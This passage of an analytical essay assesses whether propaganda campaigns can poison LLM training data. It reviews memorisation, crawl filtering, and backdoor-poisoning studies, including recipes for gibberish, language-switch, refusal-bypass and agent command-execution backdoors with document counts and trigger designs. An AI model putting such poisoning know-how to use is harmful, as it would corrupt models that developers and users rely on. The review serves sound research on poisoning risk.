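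- An RT article of January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine came back almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- A press release about a Chinese state television documentary, which Glassbridge sites had carried, also came back nearly verbatim.
- Articles from Reliable Russian News, a site of the Doppelgänger campaign, did not come back, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

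DFRLab concluded that Doppelgänger had made "little progress in compromising LLMs". The test cannot support that.

### What a recited article shows

Models do not reproduce most of their training text word for word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family DFRLab tested, reports that the 405B model reproduced training text verbatim in 1.13 percent of cases on average for sequences of length 50, and in 3.91 percent for length 1,000. Suppose DFRLab had tested recall of 20 Doppelgänger articles, all of them in the training data. If each had an independent chance of recall in that range, all 20 attempts would still fail between 45 and 80 percent of the time. DFRLab doesn't report how many articles it tested.

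Bergmanis and colleagues ran a similar test on Tilde's model, but they knew what was in its training data. They gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents it had trained on. On average, its continuations shared little wording with the second halves. Only 51 passed a loose threshold for similarity, and most of those were translations or computer code, which are easier to predict than prose. This method will usually fail to detect a news article that a model has trained on only once.

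Models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data, which may explain why the RT article was reproduced and the Doppelgänger articles were not. One of the few prose documents that Tilde's model partly reproduced was an Estonian medical text that appeared several times in its data. Barmina and colleagues searched the whole training corpora of three open models for matches and found that most of what the models reproduced without a substantial prompt was duplicated material, such as software licences and templates.

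A model reciting a passage is better evidence, but it may not have learned the passage from an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40 percent of the passages. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern obvious enough for the model to predict. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

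A long, distinctive news article doesn't follow an obvious pattern that a model could continue without having seen the text, so Llama had almost certainly trained on the RT text or something very close to it. But that text may have come from other sites, since news stories get copied, and the press release about the documentary was also on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service. The model's ability to recite such text therefore doesn't show that Glassbridge's copy had any influence.

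A model that can recite an article may still call the article's claims false when asked about them, and it would recite a much-copied fact-check just as readily. A model could also absorb a planted claim yet fail every completion test based on the original article. This could happen if a developer has web pages rewritten before training, because about two thirds of planted preference claims may survive the rewriting even though the original sentences are gone.

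Searching the training data itself is more reliable, where the developer has published it. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss model. They used it to look for slurs and chemical-weapons terms, but researchers could also search it for a campaign's articles, including slightly altered versions. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Gemini, because their developers keep the training data private.

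### A developer that removes propaganda on purpose

A single blacklist entry can eliminate any chance that text from a campaign's own domain enters the training data. Tilde's blacklist excludes the Pravda sites in every language, while its topic filter applies only to Russian text. Bergmanis and colleagues justify the topic filter by pointing to Russian law, under which publicly opposing the invasion of Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison. Russian-language web pages on the war are therefore one-sided in a way that pages in the other languages are not.

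These measures would miss a pro-Kremlin comment in English or German on an ordinary travel blog, because the blog's domain isn't blacklisted and the topic filter doesn't cover those languages. The team acknowledges that the topic filter also removes Russian forum discussions along with the propaganda. Nobody knows how much either measure changed the model's answers. The team ran no political-bias tests, partly because suitable ones don't exist for most of the model's languages, and it warns that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

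### Why a network with its own websites is different

The 0.13 percent estimate for comments can't be applied directly to the Pravda network. The first factor, 0.034, doesn't apply because the operators can publish whatever they like on their own pages. But the crawler may not visit those pages, a possibility the comment estimate leaves out. By November 2024 the crawler had collected only 37 pages of the English site, although the operators had been adding to it since 2023. *Anti-AI in the Wild* likewise found that Common Crawl had no record of one independent website that served Poison Fountain's text.

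Filters also keep or remove a comment along with the page around it, which may be a respectable article, while a Pravda page has to pass on its own text and layout. Comments are spread over thousands of unrelated sites, so their chances of survival are mostly independent, and an attacker can make up for a low survival rate by posting more. A developer who blocks a network's domains removes all the pages on them, however many there are.

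The table above can be used to estimate, very roughly, how many Pravda pages would survive if a developer did not block them. Only 28.1 percent of the unfiltered Common Crawl pages in that study were in English, and all three pipelines are meant to keep only English. An English page therefore had about a 31 percent chance of surviving FineWeb's filters, 54 percent for C4 and 0.7 percent for DCLM. If the 40,000 archived Pravda pages survived at the same rates, about 12,000 would remain after FineWeb's filters, 22,000 after C4's and 280 after DCLM's. The DCLM figure is especially uncertain because it is based on about four surviving pages in the sample. Removing duplicates across the full crawl could lower all three figures considerably, because the network publishes only copies.

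State propaganda published on state media's own sites gets through in bulk. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of FineWeb for the domains of known state media, which found 8.26 million English pages from outlets that the Russian state controls. Many are repeats, because FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter again with each new crawl. State media of all countries made up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl, but their share can be much higher in smaller languages. They accounted for 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion. A network that publishes in 47 languages may therefore matter more in some of them than its English page count suggests.

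In English, the outlets that Pravda copies have about 200 times as many pages in FineWeb as the Pravda site had in the unfiltered archive. If a model picked up a Kremlin narrative from English training data, it could easily have learned it from RT or another original source, and might have done so even if the Pravda network had never existed.

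## The finding that a near-constant number of documents implants a backdoor

The rough estimate above is that between 280 and 22,000 archived pages of Pravda's English site would survive a developer's filters. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. If propaganda works the same way, even 280 pages could be enough to influence a model, but if the share matters instead, 22,000 pages are a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

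In the newer experiment, Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 poisoned documents. If they had poisoned 0.1 percent of its training tokens, the rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, they would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

### Seventy-two models and a nonsense trigger

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed computing budget. Because larger models also got more data, the team separated the effects of size and data by also training the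 two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. It trained every combination of size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

To build each poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text in the Pile, then added the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. They scattered these documents at random through the training data. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because someone could put the trigger on a web page and make the model useless to anyone who asks about that page.

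The team chose gibberish largely for convenience, because it can be observed in a pretrained model right away. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can't be observed at that stage, because a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *T* tokens,

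perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × sum of ln *p*(token | the tokens before it) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 text excerpts that it had not trained on, once with the trigger added and once without, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because at that level the text had visibly degraded.

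That cut-off was chosen by eye, but the results don't depend on it. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model.

### From 250 documents to a share of the corpus

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. (This average is higher than the recipe suggests, presumably because the models' own tokenizer broke the random strings into smaller pieces.) The table gives the shares for six of the eight combinations of model size and data.

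| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 0.014% |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
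| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.0003% |

No single threshold for the poisoned share of the training data fits these results. In the smallest model, a share of 0.0028 percent made up of 100 documents failed, while 0.0018 percent made up of 250 documents worked. The contrast is much larger across model sizes, since the share that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model is about a seventeenth of the share that failed in the smallest. The comparison within one size is more convincing, though, because it can't be due to larger models learning faster.

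The figure of 250 is approximate because the researchers tried only three doses. The real minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it may differ by model size. In the training curves that Anthropic published, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest only after 150 to 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest backdoor, which raised perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes overlap. "Near-constant" is a fair description, and the small differences between sizes suggest that larger models are, if anything, easier to poison.

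The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters, because the poisoned documents were all about the same length. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could get one poisoned page into the training data could make it longer, which suggests that a few long pages might have the same effect as many shorter ones. If so, short texts would have less effect. At around 50 tokens each, 250 of the comments that Graf and colleagues studied contain 12,500 tokens, 3 percent of the 420,000 that worked in the experiment. Matching that total would take 8,400 comments in the final corpus. At the survival rate of about 4 percent for pages that have comments, the attacker would have to post roughly 210,000 comments, rather than the 6,300 needed for 250 to survive.

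### A backdoor that switches language

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a published copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, from halfway through its training and continued training it. They inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random place in a text and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation. They measured how often the trigger made the model change language, and checked that the model stayed in English when it saw no trigger or a similar-looking one.

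The researchers varied the share of poisoned texts from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor had about the same success rate in models trained on the same number of poisoned texts, whatever the share. The amount of clean text a model had already trained on also made no difference. Copies taken a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining all learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned texts. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before it updates its weights, which is 1,024 texts for Pythia.

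Four such batches contain about 4,100 poisoned texts, many more than 250. Part of the difference probably comes from packing so many into each batch. When the researchers put more poisoned texts into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so a second poisoned text in the same batch adds little. A real campaign's pages would rarely land in the same batch. Even so, the Pythia runs support only the claim that the count matters more than the share. They don't show that 250 is the right count for switching language, and their poisoned shares were at least 600 times the share that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model.

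Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the team continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more updates. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though the backdoors had been equally strong at the start. The team declined to generalise from three cases. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, because phrases that only resembled the trigger soon stopped activating it. Poison that a model sees early in training may therefore be weaker by the end but also harder to find.

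### Poisoning the later stage

In post-training, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of Meta's chat models, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. It increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. An equation that the researchers fitted to the results shows how weak the dependence is. With *n* training examples, *b* of them poisoned,

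success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*).

Under this formula, a success rate of 80 percent requires about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. The number needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. A computer search picked the formula from many candidates, and the researchers warn that others fit about as well within the range they tested. For the Pythia runs, the search found no dependence on the amount of clean data.

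Similar experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern. Making the model switch to German more than 80 percent of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. As the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples for Llama came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

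The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore constant only with respect to the amount of clean data. It changes with the behaviour being implanted, the training settings and the position of the poisoned documents in the training data. People outside a company know little about its training settings.

### Why the count could matter more than the share

A simple calculation shows why a rare trigger might behave this way. Suppose a model did nothing but estimate, from its training data, how often gibberish follows the trigger. If *k* poisoned documents contain the trigger and *m* ordinary documents also contain it, the estimate is

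*k* / (*k* + *m*).

An invented string appears in almost no ordinary text, so *m* is close to zero and the estimate is close to 1. Adding ten times more clean text doesn't change the estimate, because that text contains no examples of the trigger from which the model could unlearn the backdoor. If the trigger were a common phrase, *m* would grow with the corpus and the attacker would need more poisoned documents to keep the estimate high, so the poisoned share of the corpus would matter.

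Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require a series of triggers ranging from rare to common. The explanation is also too simple, because a neural network doesn't store a separate count for each string. The slow decay of the Pythia backdoor also shows that a model can forget an association without training on any counterexamples.

They suggest that two effects of model size might roughly cancel. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Two studies support the claim about learning. Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data and found that larger models picked up the harmful behaviour from less exposure, although Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. *Token-Level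 Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. A 7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of about 96 percent with five poisoned examples, fewer than a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed. Because these results come from fine-tuning, they make the suggestion plausible for pretraining but don't confirm it. However, when pretraining runs quadrupled the clean data while keeping model size fixed, there was little sign of the dilution that faster learning is supposed to cancel.

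*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical mechanism. It studies a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α, which represents the trigger's strength, and mislabels those points. The attack's success depends on π × α² if the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, and on π × α⁴ if it can also learn a curved feature that detects the trigger. To achieve the same success with a hundredth as many poisoned points, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times stronger with the straight boundary, but only about 3.2 times stronger with the curved feature.

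They present this as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, but their model predicts a constant count only if the trigger becomes stronger as the dataset grows. If the trigger's strength stays the same, π × α⁴ stays the same only if π does, so an attacker facing a dataset ten times larger would need ten times as many poisoned points. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger string in every run, although a larger model might conceivably pick it out more sharply. The result instead explains why networks that learn their own features can be poisoned with fewer points than simpler models predict.

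Older theory suggested that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to *N*/*n*, which grows with the dataset. The paper proves this in several cases. The conjecture is compatible with the experiment, because it concerns the most poison that any training method could tolerate, and ordinary training may fail well below that limit. It suggests that more clean data can protect a prediction when the data are relevant to it, but clean data contain almost no information about an invented string.

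### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean text can make a backdoor much stronger. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. But a model is known to pick up traits of the model that wrote its training data, even from unrelated text, so the researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists. A copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

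The same number of updates on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so extra training does not explain the result. The result also does not depend on passing one model's outputs to a copy. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for a bird's name and gets one that went out of use after the 1830s. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users get modern names, the share of answers to Michael in a 19th-century style rose from 8 to 72 percent.

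The proposed explanation is that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned set, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them the trait belongs to, and attributing it to the task takes a smaller change to the weights. Clean examples of the same task without the trait leave the trigger as the only candidate. The authors express this in a small regression model. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the student shows after the trigger is

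*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)).

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, while *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Another 100,000 would add less than one percentage point, because the last term is already close to zero. *L* is then approximately 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

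This limit may explain why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. A pretraining corpus always contains plenty of ordinary text that starts like the poisoned documents but continues normally, so it already supplies the contrast, and only the number of poisoned documents would still matter. This explanation is an extrapolation, because Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and treat their equation as a simplified hypothesis.

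Their other results show limits to the effect. General instruction data, which did not resemble the poisoned task, had no effect in the German and bird experiments. Even with 100,000 clean examples, implanting the backdoor took a minimum number of poisoned ones, about 500 for Qwen3-8B. Once the poisoned share fell below an average of one example per batch, more clean data weakened the backdoor again, which the equation does not predict.

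Despite that last result, 250 documents can implant a backdoor during pretraining. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the backdoor formed with only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, and a billion tokens is far more than any batch holds. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that the reason for their different outcomes is unclear, but neither supports a general rule that dilution protects a model against a backdoor.

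### A more complicated backdoor needed more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in pretraining, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them on clean data as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt worked.

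When 0.1 percent of training tokens were poisoned, the attack's success rate rose with model size from 13 to 52 to 93 percent if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. If the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate rose only from 2 to 4 to 10 percent. Every model was trained on the same corpus, so these figures show that larger models are more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned data. They can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, because neither varied.

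When the researchers lowered the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20 percent in the comparison run to about 1 percent. At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents or 0.0005 percent of tokens, the agent ran the command for 1.4 percent of prompts. These documents were short and total about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

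Post-training accounts for an unknown part of the gap, since Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor before any post-training. The results at the lower doses also come from one run each, and noise probably explains why the lowest dose did slightly better than one 20 times higher. Still, anyone who applies the number 250 to a behaviour other than gibberish needs to take this result into account.

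The wording of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as their number. Hu and colleagues wrote one set as imitation conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, and another as ordinary technical prose stating the rule as a fact. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger and each set at 0.1 percent of tokens, the prose succeeded for 93 percent of prompts and the conversations for 3 percent. Propagandists also write statements in prose, so this result is some reason to take such text seriously as poison. But the prose taught a fixed response to a particular kind of file path, and little or nothing in the rest of the corpus contradicted it.

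### Overall quality follows the share

For some outcomes the share is the better unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, planted no backdoor. They corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text, compared with a model trained in the same way on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

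Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*.

Suppose an attacker plants a fixed number of tokens, *k*, in a corpus of *N* tokens, so that ε is *k*/*N*. If *C* stays the same, making the corpus 100 times larger reduces the damage to a hundredth when *a* is 1 and to a tenth when *a* is 0.5. In either case the harm from a fixed number of documents shrinks as the corpus grows, which did not happen with the gibberish backdoor.

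In practice, *C* and *a* both changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single curve predicts the damage. The exponents were also not whole numbers, which surprised the authors. A model trained on clean data is near a minimum of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A small share ε of poison should shift the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at the minimum, it should rise in proportion to ε². The authors prove that any sufficiently smooth model behaves this way and conclude that something in real training must break the smoothness.

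Their candidate is data in which rare examples carry much of the information. They solved a simplified model of such data exactly and found that the exponent depends on the amount of data relative to the number of things to learn. For one typical setting, it is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. They describe the connection to real language models as a hypothesis. They also used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do, so the power law may not hold at a share as small as 0.00016 percent.

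The two sets of results are compatible. A model can learn a perfect response to one rare string while its general ability stays the same. When Souly and colleagues gave a poisoned Pythia model standard tests, it scored about as well as the original. The number of poisoned documents is a good measure of the dose when the planted behaviour depends on something the rest of the corpus doesn't affect, but their share of the corpus is a better measure when the poison conflicts with everything else the model is learning. A shift in opinion on a much-discussed topic is probably closer to the second case. When Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of pretrained models, a given share of poison had about the same effect at every model size.

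### What remains untested

The experimenters were more careful about the number of documents than many who quote it. Anthropic wrote that it's unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow, and that earlier work had found harmful behaviours harder to plant than gibberish. But the AI Security Institute, a British government body that worked on the study, gave the number in its announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, without mentioning that the planted behaviour was gibberish, so a reader could easily assume that the same number of documents is enough to make any change to a model.

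Souly and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that attacks become easier as models scale up. They reason that larger corpora give attackers more places to publish while the number of documents needed stays the same. The largest corpus they tested had 260 billion tokens. Tilde's model was trained on 2 trillion, about eight times as many, and the Swiss model Apertus on 15.2 trillion, about 58 times as many. Developers also now train well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Tilde's model was trained on about 67 tokens per parameter, while the highest ratio in the experiment was 40. The number of documents needed barely changed over a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, so it would be surprising if the pattern suddenly failed just beyond that range. However, nobody appears to have published a replication above 13 billion parameters, and the largest model Hu and colleagues tested had 4 billion.

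The planted behaviours were also simple, fixed responses that a program could check. None required a model to express a view about the world or maintain it when a user rephrased the question.

The experimenters ran only one small test of whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, using the language-switch backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on up to 2,000 examples in which someone asks a question in German and gets an answer in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 percent. The test favours the defender because the examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, and a company that didn't know what the backdoor did could not choose them so well.

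## Why a narrative is not a trigger

A good backdoor stays hidden from ordinary users, but propaganda is meant to reach them. Souly and colleagues counted it as a success when their language-switch backdoor did nothing without its trigger. For a propaganda campaign, the same result would be a failure, because people who asked ordinary questions would never see its message.

The two effects also call for different comparisons. For a backdoor with trigger *t* and planted behaviour *b*, the size of the effect is

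P(*b* | prompt with *t*) − P(*b* | same prompt without *t*).

Both probabilities come from the same model, so anyone who knows the trigger can measure the effect. For a narrative shift towards a claim *c*, the size of the effect is

average over ordinary questions on the topic of [P(answer supports *c*, poisoned model) − P(answer supports *c*, clean model)],

where the clean model had the same training without the planted text. A single answer that supports *c* proves little, because the clean model might have given it too.

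The table compares the gibberish backdoor with a narrative shift on five points.

| | Gibberish backdoor | Narrative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Competing clean text | Almost none, since nobody else uses the trigger | Everything else in the corpus on the same subject |
| Wording of the question | The trigger is the same string every time | The effect must carry over to questions worded in many ways |
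| Special string | Required | None |
| Measure of success | A jump in perplexity | Which claims the answers support, compared with a clean model |
| Post-training | Very unlikely to include the trigger | May address the topic directly |

### Rewording, measurement and later training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how well a model learns a new fact beyond the exact sentence it read. They continued pretraining partly trained copies of OLMo and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After each insertion, the model gave a higher probability to the missing words of a sentence copied from the passage. The probability rose less for a paraphrase of that sentence, and least for a statement that combined facts from several sentences.

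When the researchers reworded the passage for each insertion, the gap between the copied sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. Exact copies produced a larger rise at first, but the rise faded faster, and by the end of the run copying and rewording had about the same effect. Copied articles like those of the Pravda network can therefore teach a model something if deduplication doesn't remove them.

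The choice of test can make a narrative shift look far larger than it is. Tian and Rizoiu (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and compared each model with a copy trained on true statements. When the test compared only the true and false capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a second test, a fixed program picked each country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the truthfully trained ones. Zhang and colleagues scored their triggerless attack by comparing the probabilities of two answers, so their success rates may not predict how a model handles a claim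 in other tasks.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that later training removed a false capital only if it covered that country. After 2,048 more updates on text that never mentioned those countries, the number of prompts that drew the false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct statements suppressed the false answers. In a version of the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the models again preferred the true capital when asked directly after this training, but the program still picked the right city only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

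A company that trains its chatbot on sample answers about the war in Ukraine may well correct a planted narrative about the war, even if the company has never heard of the campaign. The company is much less likely to have sample answers about a minor official in a small town, so its training is probably less likely to correct a planted narrative about that official.

### A simple model of competing text

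The fraction *k*/(*k* + *m*), which gives a possible reason why rare triggers are easy to plant, can also illustrate the problem facing a propagandist. Suppose a model's answer simply follows the share of relevant documents on each side, with *k* planted texts among *m* others on the same question. For 250 planted texts, the fraction gives these weights:

| Other texts on the question (*m*) | Weight of the planted texts |
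|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0025 |

An invented trigger corresponds to the first row. If a narrative is about a subject that many people write about, *m* grows with the corpus, so a fixed number of planted texts has less influence.

The calculation also has to account for texts that already made the same claim. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 documents on a question support the Kremlin's version because they come from state media or quote it. If a campaign adds 250 more, their share rises from 10 percent to 10.2 percent. A model could repeat the claim fairly often, but the campaign would have contributed almost nothing to that.

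Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, came close to testing the fraction directly. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on true and false versions of the same facts, such as Paris or Marseille as the capital of France. When 10 percent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time, and at 90 percent or more they gave it over 55 percent of the time.

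Typically 25 to 35 percent of the answers matched neither version. If we assume 30 percent and leave those answers out, the false version's share of the rest was close to its share of the texts. It was 7 to 13 percent when a tenth of the texts were false, and 39 to 47 percent when half were.

The details fit less well. If a model counted documents, common facts should be the hardest to change, since its original pretraining contained so many texts about them. In this experiment, the common, concrete facts shifted most, while specialised or dated ones were comparatively stable. The models also tended to flip abruptly after long periods without change, whereas the fraction changes smoothly.

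Whether false statements agree with one another may matter too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Based on frequency alone, the correct solution would get half the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59 percent. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size.

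Propaganda that sticks to one story resembles the consistent rule, which suggests that a model may not favour the truth just because it is true. But the experiments used tiny models doing algebra and arithmetic, and one consistent rule in a separate test did somewhat worse, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain. A false story about a war also has to fit with thousands of facts the model has learned about that war.

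### Recall and the number of documents

Researchers have more evidence on how models learn true facts than on how they learn false ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and, for each one, counted the pretraining documents that mention both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

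To check that the documents caused the difference, the team deleted all the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare facts weren't simply harder.

If accuracy rose evenly with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, a model would answer only about 40 percent of questions correctly at 250 documents, the number that reliably planted a backdoor. The comparison is rough because an attacker would state the claim in every document, whereas only a third of the relevant documents in a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked contained enough information to answer the question. Still, recall of a fact improves gradually as the number of documents grows by several orders of magnitude, and these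 results give no sign of a threshold at which recall suddenly jumps.

A newer and larger comparison points the same way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated checker to score how accurate they were. For the 16 models in the main analysis, they fitted the equation

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

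where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in the literature raised quality by about 0.08. A tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. Their measure of *S* is a count of publications, which stands in for the unknown number of training documents.

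Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it can keep fully separate, so each fact has to stand out against interference from all the others. Repetition strengthens a fact, and a larger model reduces the interference. If they are right, the fraction *k*/(*k* + *m*) is incomplete, because everything else the model has learned interferes even with a claim that nobody disputes.

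Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Hubble*, where they inserted artificial biographies and other texts up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised nearly every kind of inserted text less well. Nobody else had written about the people in the artificial biographies, so the planted share of the text about them was 100% in both corpora, and that share predicts no difference in memorisation.

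Forgetting is a likely explanation. Chang and colleagues found that a model loses part of what it gained from a passage before it sees the passage again, and a larger corpus puts more text between two appearances. Wei and colleagues also found that a model forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, whereas texts that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread throughout. It isn't clear why dilution barely affected the gibberish backdoor. One difference is that all its documents taught a single crude response, while each biography contained nine separate details.

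### False claims implanted through synthetic documents

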